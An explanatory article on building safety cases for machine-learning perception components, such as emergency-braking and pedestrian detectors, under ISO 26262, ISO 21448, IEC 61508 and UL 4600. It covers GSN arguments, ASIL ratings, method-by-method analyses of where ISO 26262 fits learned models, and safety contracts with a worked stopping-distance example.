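# Safety Cases for Machine Learning under Existing Safety Standards

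## Safety cases, safety standards and what machine learning changes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers in the nuclear, railway and offshore oil industries have written safety cases for decades. The practice spread through the car industry after 2011, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 26262, its functional safety standard for road vehicles.

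The standards behind this practice were developed for software that people write line by line. Cars, trains and medical devices now also contain ML components, whose behaviour comes from a trained model rather than written program logic. Manufacturers still have to show that these products are safe, usually under the older standards.

Automatic emergency braking is a small example of the difficulty. A camera films the road, a detector identifies vehicles ahead, and a controller applies the brakes if a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. The detector is often a neural network trained on labelled images. The system can cause harm by failing to brake for a real car, or by braking hard when there is no obstacle and a lorry is close behind. The second hazard, unintended braking, is enough to show how a safety case works.

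### Claim, argument and evidence

The general standard for these documents, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance — Part 2* (2022), uses the term assurance case, which covers an argument about any property of a system. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. It contains a claim, evidence, and an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim in a given context, so test reports alone are not a safety case.

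Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. The most popular notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in the 1990s. It breaks a claim into sub-claims until each rests on evidence, and it shows context and assumptions alongside. In words, a small GSN diagram for the braking function might read:

- Goal 1: Unintended braking poses no unreasonable risk.
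  - Context: motorways, day or night, rain but no snow, up to 130 km/h.
  - Assumption: drivers behind keep a normal distance.
  - Strategy: argue over each cause of unintended braking.
    - Goal 2: Faults in the electronics or software do not cause it. Evidence: fault analysis, hardware failure rates, software test results.
    - Goal 3: False detections do not cause it more often than the agreed limit.
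      - Goal 3.1: The detector rarely reports a vehicle where there is none. Evidence: results on recorded drives.
      - Goal 3.2: A radar check blocks most of the false reports that remain. Evidence: track tests with artificial false reports.

The context line describes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, such as roads, weather and speeds.

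ISO/IEC/IEEE list several sources of doubt in a case like this. The inference may fail, because Goals 2 and 3 do not establish Goal 1 if unintended braking has another cause, such as an attacker who gets into the car's network. The context may not hold, because drivers on a crowded motorway do not keep a normal distance. The evidence may also be poor. If the recorded drives contain hardly any overhead signs, good results on those drives are weak evidence that the system handles such signs correctly.

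A confidence argument addresses doubts of this last kind by explaining why a piece of evidence deserves the weight it has in the safety case. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe a scheme from 2011 in which engineers attach confidence arguments to marked points in the diagram. These arguments can cover context and inference as well as evidence. The scheme does not produce an overall figure for how likely the top claim is to be wrong. Other researchers have tried to calculate one, for instance with Bayesian inference, but Burton and Herd point out that somebody has to supply the confidence values for the calculation, and those are partly a matter of judgement too.

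ISO/IEC/IEEE define an assurance case as having a "convincing and sound" argument, where "sound" means that the premises are true and the conclusion must follow from them. Few real safety cases would meet that requirement. But elsewhere in the document they ask only that the argument establish its claims to a specified level of confidence, which is much closer to what engineers do. They also set no requirements on the quality of the contents, so a case can follow the format in every detail and still be unconvincing.

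Many products need much the same safety argument, so developers can write it once as an argument pattern, a reusable safety-case template with blanks for the details of a particular system. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues go further and propose writing a complete template for a whole product family, such as adaptive cruise control, before anyone builds the first product. The template specifies in advance which kinds of evidence the developer will need and what would make each piece acceptable. They identify completeness as one of the hardest things to argue. Showing that all known hazards are mitigated is not enough if the developer has missed some, so they also require an argument that the search for hazards was thorough enough and that the people who did it were competent.

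### From a hazard to a line of code

Developers find claims like Goal 1 through hazard analysis. They list the ways the system could cause harm and the situations in which it could do so, then rate each combination. ISO 26262 uses three scales: severity (S1 to S3), exposure to the situation (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), which is whether the people involved, including drivers of other vehicles, can still avoid the harm.

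Suppose the car brakes at full force on a motorway with a lorry behind it. The crash could kill (S3), cars spend much of their time in motorway traffic (E4), and the lorry driver can do very little (C3). These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), which sets how rigorous development must be. Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives ASIL D. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, to C, then B, then A, and below that ordinary quality management is enough. A developer who limits automatic braking to a force that following drivers can usually cope with therefore lowers the level without changing the detector. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, in a safety case, the claim that the ASIL is correct rests on three sub-claims, one for each rating.

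The safety goal derived from the hazard is that the car shall not brake hard unless there is an obstacle. Developers then refine this goal, which at system level might become a rule that the controller commands full braking only when camera and radar agree on an obstacle. One software requirement under that rule might be to reject any radar reading older than 50 milliseconds. A programmer can implement this in a few lines of code, and a reviewer can check the code against the requirement.

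Engineers picture the process as a V. The left arm runs from the safety goal down through increasingly detailed requirements to the code at the bottom. The right arm runs back up through the tests, each placed opposite the requirement it checks. A unit test checks the 50-millisecond rule, an integration test checks the agreement between camera and radar, and driving tests check the safety goal. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, gives this V model as the reference process for the whole series.

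The same vocabulary includes ASIL decomposition, which is important for learned models. Developers give redundant requirements to sufficiently independent elements, and each element may then carry a lower ASIL. A team that doubts its learned detector has a reason to assign most of the safety burden to the radar. The safety argument then depends on the two being independent, and they may not be. For example, a metal gantry over the road can cause both to give a false report at once.

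### What the four standards ask for

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in any industry. Committees use it as the basis for standards in particular sectors, such as ISO 26262, which adapts it for series-production road vehicles. Both standards address functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, meaning hardware faults and design errors.

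A system can be dangerous without malfunctioning. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases under the term safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from performance limits or foreseeable misuse. The standard applies to functions that depend on perceiving the surroundings well, from emergency braking to full automation. It excludes airbags and stability control, for which the industry already has trusted tests. Its introduction lists machine learning as an area where SOTIF problems are especially relevant.

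UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is a narrower standard from the American safety organisation UL. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it applies to a detector in a driverless taxi but not to the same detector used for emergency braking in an ordinary car.

| Standard | Does it prescribe methods? | Does it require a safety case? | Does it ask for quantitative criteria? |
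|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Yes, according to a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 | Not under that name | Yes, failure limits for safety functions, which developers calculate for random hardware failures |
| ISO 26262 | Yes, according to ASIL | Yes | Only for random hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 | Mostly guidance on design, testing and monitoring | It supplies a general framework for the argument | It asks for acceptance criteria, which may be numerical or qualitative |
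| UL 4600 | No | Yes, the case is the core of the standard | The developer chooses them and has to defend the choice |

The main difference between the second row and the fourth is that ISO 26262 starts from the work a developer must do, while UL 4600 starts from the safety argument. Under ISO 26262, the safety case gathers the results of that work. Chowdhury and colleagues call the standard predominantly process-based, and found that for 218 of its 349 core requirements they could turn a sequence of process steps more or less directly into a chain of claims, usually by reversing the order. The first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), already required a claim-based safety case and included long lists of prompts to stop developers from forgetting things.

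ISO 21448 is organised around scenarios, which developers classify as known or unknown and as hazardous or not hazardous. They then try to find unknown hazardous scenarios and to make the known ones harmless, for example by changing a sensor or restricting where the function works. A separate clause covers the risk from hazardous scenarios that remain unknown at release, which is probably the larger concern for a camera on a public road.

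Three of the four standards are under revision in late 2026. The second edition of IEC 61508, published in April 2010 (IEC, 2010), is still current. Voting on the general part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. The new edition includes a clarification on AI. In the draft that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the standard applies in full only to the class of AI software that existing safety methods can handle. A harder class needs extra requirements from a separate technical specification. For the hardest class, only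 the hardware that runs the software can have a safety integrity level.

ISO 26262 is in its second edition, from 2018. A twelve-week ballot on the draft third edition opened on 14 October 2026, and HORIBA MIRA expects publication in the last quarter of 2027 (*Evolution of Functional Safety*, 2025). UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) lists AI among the topics for the new edition. But the draft's scope, as given for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, still excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 would still cover a detector that works as built but reports cars that are not there.

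That standard is in its first edition, from June 2022. According to ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, the second edition is still a working draft, which ISO began to study on 3 July 2026, so publication is probably not close. UL 4600 is in its third edition, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced in March of that year. The main addition was driverless lorries. None of the four standards is specifically about machine learning, unlike ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles.

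### Rigour in place of measurement

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware because engineers can use tests and field data to estimate how often electronic parts break. It sets none for software because software does not wear out. Software fails whenever certain inputs reach a mistake in the code, and how often that happens depends on traffic, weather and much else that nobody knows beforehand.

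The committee made the development work depend on the ASIL. For higher levels, the standard recommends stricter methods for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing the code. In ISO's wording, the levels determine which requirements apply "to avoid unreasonable residual risk". This assumes that enough rigour in development lowers residual risk to an acceptable level, even if its numerical value is unknown.

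This is a reasonable assumption for a brake controller, because engineers know the typical mistakes in such code (a division by zero, a stale sensor value, a pointer to the wrong place) and have methods that find them. But nothing in the standard links completing a set of methods to a failure rate. Burton and Herd observe that it is often unclear what level of residual risk an assurance argument has established, because so much depends on expert judgement and on chains of reasoning that the standards have made familiar. The assumption also encourages the "tick box" mentality that HORIBA MIRA sees, although ISO 26262 is a process framework that specifies what developers have to do and not necessarily how.

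A second, underlying assumption is that the intended functionality is safe. According to ISO 21448, the ISO 26262 series starts from this assumption and covers faults that make the system deviate from that functionality. This requires that someone can write down what the system should do, and that any system matching the description is safe, so the remaining job is to find mismatches. All of this holds for the 50-millisecond rule.

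### What a trained model changes

It does not hold for the detector. On the left arm of the V, a developer has to write the requirement "report a vehicle when there is one". At the next step down, the developer should specify what a vehicle looks like in terms of pixels, but nobody can. Developers instead collect labelled images and train a function to fit them. These examples replace the specification, but they are incomplete because they include only the lorries somebody filmed, in the weather on those days. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify. Any complicated system has this gap, but here it falls in the middle of the V, where the old process relied on having a written requirement to test against.

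The model also makes errors when nothing has malfunctioned, and ISO 21448 describes these errors with two terms. An insufficiency is a limitation of a model or its specification that can produce an unsafe output without any malfunction, and a triggering condition is a circumstance in the input or environment that exposes it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle and brakes. The camera, processor and code may all be working correctly. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle at that moment.

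Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose the detector processes 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, and reports a vehicle that is not there in one frame out of a million. It will then make a false report about once in nine hours of driving. The controller can wait until several frames in a row agree, but this helps less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent, because a sign that resembles a van in one frame will probably resemble a van in the next.

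ISO holds that the measures against insufficiencies differ from those against design errors and belong in their own standard. It concedes that an insufficiency could also be read as a design error, which ISO 26262 already covers. Separating the two seems right for the braking example. A programmer who finds a design error can remove it by correcting the line. If the detector confuses signs with vans, a developer can add pictures of signs and train it again. This will probably make the confusion rarer, but it may leave some of it and can change the output on images that have nothing to do with signs.

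Machine learning also makes software harder to inspect. A reviewer can read the routine with the 50-millisecond rule and see that it is right, but the detector consists of millions of numbers and a short program that multiplies and adds them, and the faults are seldom in the program. This makes branch coverage, the share of a program's decision branches that the tests have executed, less useful. High coverage of a hand-written controller suggests that the tests have exercised most of its logic, but a single image may run nearly all of a neural network's code, so the resulting figure is close to meaningless.

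All of this existed in some form before machine learning. A hand-written radar filter also makes mistakes under metal gantries, and ISO 21448 applies to it too. But its designers can usually say what rule it follows and where they expect that rule to fail. Designers of a learned detector mostly have to find this out by testing. Burton and Herd reported in 2023 that the industry had no consensus on which set of methods is sufficient to evaluate an ML function in a safety-critical setting.

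If rigour cannot replace measurement, a developer needs something to measure against. An acceptance criterion is the level of risk or failure that the system must not exceed to count as acceptably safe. A validation target is a measurable value, and reaching it in testing or analysis supports the claim that the system meets an acceptance criterion. For unintended braking, the criterion might be a maximum number of incidents per hour, derived from accident statistics, and the target might be an endurance run of a certain length without an incident. ISO notes that one criterion may need several targets. It also allows criteria without an incident rate. For example, engineers can compare an unwanted steering correction with a gust of side wind that drivers are known to handle.

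These definitions do not supply the number, a way to derive a detector's error rate from incidents per hour for the whole car, or a reason to believe that the error rate on test images will hold on the road. Since 2017, researchers and standards bodies have proposed quite different ways to fill these gaps. Each can be assessed by asking what it claims, what work it requires, and what evidence would be enough.

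## Checking ISO 26262 against machine learning, method by method

The most direct way to find out how far ISO 26262 covers a learned model is to check each requirement against one and mark those that don't make sense. Researchers at the University of Waterloo did this twice. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) identifies five places where the standard should treat an ML component differently from other software. One is in the hazard analysis of Part 3, and the other four are in Part 6, which covers software development. A year later, two of the three researchers went through each requirement in Part 6 and wrote replacements for those that did not fit ML.

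### Five mismatches

The 2011 edition defined a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues objected that a steering assistant can lead to harm without malfunctioning, because drivers may overestimate it and stop watching the road, or may, after years of assistance, lose the skill they need to take over. They recommended broadening the definition to include harmful interactions between people and the vehicle. ISO 21448 now covers part of this as foreseeable misuse, but the gradual loss of a skill is not really misuse.

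A learned model can also have faults that no program has, for example in its training set or learning algorithm. Salay and colleagues wanted the standard to require tools that find these faults, such as a technique for tracing wrong classifications back to bad training data. They thought the existing failure analysis could stay, because a model fails as other software does, by giving a wrong output for some input. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because ISO 26262 has no numerical target for software failures, and developers of a learned model know from the start that it will have an error rate.

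The missing specification is a larger problem. Salay and colleagues proposed that the requirements should depend on whether developers can specify the function completely. If they can, the standard can require an ordinary program. For other functions, including most perception tasks, it should allow machine learning and relax the demand for a complete specification. Developers would then have to specify the training set, measure its coverage and write down whatever partial rules they know. At high ASILs, more data alone will probably not make errors rare enough, so the standard should also require fault tolerance, such as two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets.

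Salay and colleagues' firmest advice was that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands without separate lane detection or path planning. The standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components that an assessor can understand one at a time. During training, an end-to-end network may develop parts that resemble such components, but these can change arbitrarily when developers retrain it on slightly different data. In some cases it also needs exponentially more training data. In their summary, Salay and colleagues go further and would allow ML only at component level. Parts of the industry have nevertheless adopted end-to-end learning, and such driving models are on public roads in 2026.

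The last mismatch is in the techniques themselves. Part 6 lists them in tables and rates each one, for each ASIL, as highly recommended, recommended or neither. Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques, 34 of which apply to a single software unit, and sorted those 34 by whether they still work for an ML component:

- Some work unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. A tester can try boundary values without knowing what is inside. Fault injection also works, since an engineer can break links in a network or change its weights at random.
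- Some need adapting. Reviewers cannot walk through a neural network as they would walk through code.
- Some make sense only for code, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

About 40% of the 34 techniques do not apply at all. Salay and colleagues added that the highly recommended techniques that work unchanged are mostly for the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

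About 14 of the 34 techniques, or 40%, do not apply to machine learning. Most of these are probably among the ten design principles for source code, such as limited use of pointers and no recursion. This makes the figure less worrying, since a neural network has no variable names and loses nothing when a rule against reusing them does not apply. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard state the purpose of each technique. The rule on variable names would then become a requirement to use accepted ways of making an implementation clear. This would be difficult to apply to neural networks because engineers mostly lack the conventions for them that they have for code.

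### Scoring the two obstacles

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, extended the analysis to every software requirement in Part 6, focusing on supervised learning. They counted 83 methods, eight more than the earlier count, which probably left out the coding guidelines. They trace most of the misfit to two obstacles. Perception tasks have no complete specification, and many models are not interpretable, meaning people cannot follow how they reach their outputs.

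To see how much damage each obstacle does, they calculated what share of the methods for verification (such as inspection and formal proof) and for testing a developer could still use. For a given ASIL, *a*, the score is:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods *m* of the given type. R is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL, 1 if it recommends the method, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the method is still usable and 0 otherwise. The final figure is the average over the four ASILs.

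The 2011 table of mechanisms for handling software errors is a simple example because it has only four entries, although Salay and Czarnecki did not score it. If the car's computer lacks the capacity to run a second version of the software in parallel, only the other three mechanisms remain.

| Mechanism | Usable (C) | R at ASIL A | R at ASIL B | R at ASIL C | R at ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
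| Static recovery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graceful degradation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent parallel redundancy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Correcting codes for data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The average is 0.87. The loss does not lower the score at ASIL A, but it reduces it by a third at ASIL D, where the standard relies most on redundancy.

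For the real ISO 26262 tables, Salay and Czarnecki found that 0.50 of verification and 0.52 of testing still apply when the model is interpretable but has no specification. When it has a specification but is not interpretable, 0.26 of verification and 0.97 of testing still apply. The lack of interpretability hardly affects testing because a tester has to know the right answer but not how the model arrives at it. It affects verification more because inspection requires a reader who understands the implementation.

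Salay and Czarnecki give no score for a model with both obstacles, which is the usual situation for a neural network that detects pedestrians, but their figures set limits on it. If every method that works with each obstacle separately also works with both together, testing would score between 0.49 and 0.52, and verification between 0 and 0.26. About half of the testing methods would then remain usable, and at most about a quarter of the verification methods.

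### Replacement requirements

The first new requirement is that, before using machine learning, developers must assess whether an ordinary program could acceptably meet the safety requirement. If one could, they must write it instead. Salay and Czarnecki give "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" as a requirement that nobody can completely specify, because nobody can list the conditions that make something a pedestrian. They think developers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and write a program for it using radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and signal processing.

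Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the second requirement is often enough to avoid collisions. It is not enough if the car must hit one of two obstacles and has to identify which is a person. Developers can also split a component, program the part they can specify and leave the rest to a model. The gate is sensible, but the obstacle requirement is probably harder to specify than it looks. A car that stops for every radar echo will brake for metal gantries and drifting plastic bags, which brings back the hazard of unintended braking.

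If machine learning passes the gate, the developers have to write a specification of the data set and the strongest partial specification they can. A partial specification is a formal constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy. It may allow several outputs for the same input, whereas a complete specification allows exactly one. The strongest one leaves as little as possible for the model to learn from examples. Unlike a training set, a partial specification can cover infinitely many inputs, including ones that nobody has filmed.

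One general form is a precondition and a postcondition: for every input that meets the first, the input and output together must meet the second. Safety contracts have much the same form. For a classifier F that answers whether image I shows a pedestrian, developers can write several kinds of rule:

- A sufficient condition: if I meets it, F(I) must be yes. The example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing. A person in a wheelchair does not meet this condition but is still a pedestrian.
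- A necessary condition: if F(I) is yes, I must meet it. The example is an object less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. A dustbin meets this condition too.
- An invariant: a change g to the image that must not change the answer, so that F(g(I)) = F(I). Examples are moving the contents one pixel to the right and adding snow.

Developers can use such rules throughout the process. They can add artificial snow to a labelled picture and keep the label, choose a type of network that is insensitive to position, penalise violations during training, or check the model's outputs while the car is driving.

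The rules have exceptions, however. A mannequin in a shop window has the arms and legs expected of a pedestrian, so Salay and Czarnecki suggest a further rule about shop windows. Moving the image by a pixel is harmless until part of the pedestrian leaves the frame. Salay and Czarnecki say that the two conditions on pedestrians hold only with high likelihood. A rule meant to cover all inputs then covers nearly all of them, and somebody has to estimate the share it misses.

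### The grounding problem

The sufficient condition also has a deeper difficulty, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. They write in first-order logic that the image contains two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, all connected. The formula is precise, but a computer that receives an array of pixels cannot check it until someone defines a leg, an arm, a torso and a head in terms of pixels, and none of these is easier to define that way than a pedestrian.

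They propose a specification language that is closer to the input. A deformable part model, for example, represents a body as a flexible arrangement of parts. Software can match the model against an image, and people can judge by looking at it whether it captures what they mean. Their proposal allows any language that formally describes a large set of cases, lets people understand the limits of that set and supports automatic reasoning about it.

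This is a real concession, because developers train a deformable part model partly from examples. Some of the uncertainty moves from the model into the specification, which then needs its own evidence. Simple rules have the same problem. To apply the height limit, the system must estimate the object's distance, and that estimate can be wrong.

### Data, training and testing

The data set specification has to ensure that the data cover the input domain and that high-risk situations are better represented than harmless ones, so that the model makes fewer errors where errors do more damage. Salay and Czarnecki borrow methods from software testing, in which developers divide the inputs by characteristics such as lighting, weather or posture and sample from the combinations. Five characteristics with four values each already give 1,024 combinations, so coverage soon requires a lot of data.

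Developers must then check the collected data against the specification and quantify the remaining uncertainty. Some unseen inputs resemble known ones closely enough to take the same label, as with the added snow. For the rest, Salay and Czarnecki admit that the way forward is less clear. They suggest searching for rare cases in simulation, or arguing that safety-relevant situations very probably do not fall into this group. A safety case would depend heavily on that argument, and they do not show how to make it.

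They also add rules for the model and its training. Developers should choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and justify any other choice in the safety case. Every feature the model uses must have a causal connection to the output, so a pedestrian detector must not use the average brightness of an image, even if it correlates with pedestrians in the data. An analysis of the training procedure must cover differences between training and operation, gradual changes in the environment, overfitting, and whether the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) penalises dangerous errors more than other errors.

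Part 6 requires unit tests to show that software does what its specification says. Salay and Czarnecki therefore conclude that every failure on the test set is serious, at any ASIL, and needs careful assessment. A detector that is right on 99.9% of 100,000 test images leaves 100 failures to assess. Developers must also check why a test passed, because a model may find the pedestrian by recognising the zebra crossing.

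Salay and Czarnecki also say that the maximum acceptable error rate depends on the safety requirements and their ASIL. But neither they nor ISO 26262 gives a rule for converting ASIL D into a permitted error rate for a detector, so a quantitative criterion still has no threshold.

If developers cannot make errors rare enough, the architecture has to deal with them. Salay and Czarnecki describe six patterns. In a safety envelope, a programmed component enforces a stricter requirement, such as avoiding all objects, and the model only optimises behaviour within those limits. In a simplex architecture, the pedestrian detector decides when its confidence is high; otherwise, a programmed rule treats every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. In a gated architecture, programmed rules classify whatever they can and pass the rest to the model. The other three patterns take a vote among different models,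 monitor outputs for violations of the partial specification, and collect low-confidence images to improve the data set.

The simplex architecture does not help when the detector is confidently wrong. Salay and Czarnecki note that a common measure of confidence, an input's distance from the model's decision boundary, becomes less reliable for rare inputs, which are where the fallback matters most.

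### Other attempts to fit the process

Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, built on the 2017 classification of ISO 26262's unit-level techniques. Of the 34 techniques, 27 are highly recommended at ASIL D, and seven of those need adapting for machine learning. They asked two functional safety experts how to adapt them. Both wanted to move requirements from the finished network to its training and architecture, and to design tests that detect when a model is uncertain or operating outside the range of its training data.

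The recommendation for branch coverage, one of the seven techniques, was that existing tools already cover it. But Henriksson and colleagues call full branch coverage of a neural network irrelevant, and would rather know how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Two interviews are weak evidence, but branch coverage is a good example of a method that can be applied and still gives the developer very little useful information.

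For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), Borg, Englund and colleagues held six workshops with engineers from the Swedish vehicle industry, reviewed 64 papers, and surveyed 49 practitioners in 2017, mostly from the automotive and aerospace industries. Only 10 of the 49 thought their organisation was well prepared to verify and validate safety-critical ML.

The workshops produced a list of open questions about ISO 26262. Does a neural network count as a unit or a component? How much test coverage is enough? May developers treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure and apply the standard's numerical hardware targets to it?

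The analogy behind that last idea is weak because electronic parts break at different times in different cars, whereas cars with the same detector will all misread the same image.

The engineers in the workshops favoured a safety cage, a monitor that checks whether the input resembles the training data and hands control to non-ML software if it does not. Survey respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising way to check ML systems and probabilistic methods the least promising. But anyone who has to argue for a failure rate from simulated tests still needs a statistical argument to relate the results to performance on the road. Borg and colleagues concluded that closing the gap between ISO 26262 and machine learning probably requires new standards rather than incremental updates.

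Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, took the opposite view and kept the standard's structure. They argued that a new standard would take years to negotiate and might contradict the existing ones, and that car makers already expect their suppliers to follow ISO 26262. They assigned each ML activity to one of the standard's work products, the documents and other results it requires from each phase. To cover hazards that arise without a malfunction, they also followed ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448.

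Radlak and colleagues disagree with Salay and Czarnecki about where to begin. They start with the concept phase and continue through monitoring cars already sold. If ML experts join only when software development starts under Part 6, other engineers have already chosen the sensors and processors. A team that then wants two different networks for redundancy may find that the car has hardware for only one.

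The example is an automated lane-keeping system for dry motorways in daylight, at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the model misdetects the lane because it encounters a new pattern, and the safety goal is to prevent the car from leaving its lane. Two different ML algorithms are supposed to detect the lane and vote on the result. The safety analysis shows that both use similar network architectures and the same training data, so they could make the same errors. Another analysis reveals that someone produced the second, supposedly independent set of labels by shifting the first by a constant amount. The findings are invented but believable, and they show that existing ISO 26262 work products can catch mistakes specific to ML.

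The proposal does not cover pass/fail criteria for safety, and Radlak and colleagues call it preliminary because nobody had yet used it to develop a full system. The example requires a lane-position error below "the defined threshold" but gives no threshold and no way to derive one.

### What the counts measure

The 40% and the four scores measure how well the text of the 2011 edition fits machine learning, not how safe any model is. Radlak and colleagues also note that the work of Salay and colleagues does not cover how effective the techniques are against the new kinds of failure.

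Salay and Czarnecki note that branch coverage applies directly to a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If a team replaced a good neural network with a decision tree that missed twice as many pedestrians, more of the methods in ISO 26262 would apply, but the car would be more dangerous.

The weights in the score come from the standard's recommendations, which its committee made with handwritten code in mind. Sources also differ on the basic count. Radlak and colleagues report that 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques are usable directly or after adaptation, while the 2017 text implies about 60%. The scores still help show where a developer will need a new argument. They suggest, for example, that a better specification would restore far more of the testing methods than a more interpretable model would.

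The text has also changed since the 2011 edition of Part 6, which ISO has withdrawn. The foreword to the 2018 edition lists the main changes, including requirements for lorries and motorcycles and guidance on semiconductors, but nothing on machine learning. According to weeklylife, a Korean blog, the new edition dropped the tables of mechanisms for detecting and handling software errors, because developers should choose such mechanisms through a safety analysis. That would remove ten of the 83 methods, including the four in the worked example. The blog also reports changed ratings, such as semi-formal design notations going from highly recommended to recommended at ASIL B. Neither change affects the verification and testing scores, which come from other tables.

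The third edition may go further. In 2024 UL Solutions expected it to tailor the application of Part 6 to machine learning and extend an annex on software configuration to cover it. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Part 6 of the first draft had received about 300 comments, more than any other part. Omnex expects publication in the second quarter of 2028, somewhat later than HORIBA MIRA does. It still lists the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift, among the gaps the committees have to close.

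## Safety contracts for learned perception functions

The studies above start from a table of methods and assess which suit a learned model. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, instead started from the claim that has to be true and then looked for evidence to support it, which they call arguing from "first principles". A manufacturer still has to conform to ISO 26262, because hardware faults and design errors remain dangerous, but conformity is only one part of the safety case.

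The example is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network common in image processing, which finds objects in camera images so that a self-driving car can avoid them. The top claim is that the residual risk from insufficiencies in this detector is acceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on the rest of the car as well as the detector. Missing one pedestrian in fifty may be tolerable if a lidar catches nearly all of the pedestrians the detector misses, but not if the car has only the camera.

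### Assumptions and guarantees

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann recommend giving each component a safety contract, which sets guarantees that the output must meet whenever stated assumptions about the inputs hold. For a component that detects people, the guarantees might specify how far away it must locate a person, how large the sideways error in the person's position may be, and how often it may miss people (false negatives) or report people who are not there (false positives). The paper leaves these limits as variables, and each can depend on the car's speed or the time left before a collision.

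The assumptions are of three kinds:

- The operational profile, meaning which objects occur in the environment and how often.
- The inputs, for example that the camera's resolution is high enough to show a person 100 metres away.
- The potential of the method, meaning that the chosen network can meet the requirements if it gets the right settings and training data.

The last of these, that the network can meet its requirements, seems out of place because it is close to what the safety case is supposed to show. The other two concern the world outside the model, and other engineers can check them.

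Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, later wrote the contract as a formula. With *M* for the trained model, *A* for the assumptions and *G* for the guarantees, it amounts to:

For every input *i*: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

A safety contract has the same form as the partial specifications of Salay and Czarnecki, but it also divides responsibility between the detector and the rest of the car. A tester looks for an input that meets the contract's assumptions but produces an output that violates its guarantees. If the contract assumes that there is no snow, a pedestrian missed in a snowstorm does not count as a violation. Some other part of the safety case then has to show that the car will not drive itself in snow.

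### From "detect a pedestrian" to a testable contract

A developer could fill in a safety contract as follows, using invented but realistic numbers. A car drives through a town at up to 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second. It takes half a second to react to a detection and then brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road. It covers 6.9 metres before the brakes act and 12.1 metres while braking, so it needs 19 metres to stop. The developer decides that the detector must find pedestrians from 30 metres away, which leaves a margin of 11 metres.

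- **Size.** If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object of height H at distance d is 1,000 × H/d pixels tall in the image. A child one metre tall is 33 pixels tall at 30 metres. Somebody has to choose the smallest person the contract covers. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* gives 50 centimetres as an example of a lower limit, which would be 17 pixels.
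- **Occlusion.** The detector must still find a person when, say, a parked car hides half of the body.
- **Position error.** One pixel corresponds to 3 centimetres at 30 metres, so a permitted sideways error of 30 centimetres is 10 pixels.
- **Consecutive misses.** At ten frames a second, the car travels 1.4 metres per frame. After seven misses in a row it still has 20.3 metres left and can stop. After eight it has 18.9 metres and cannot.

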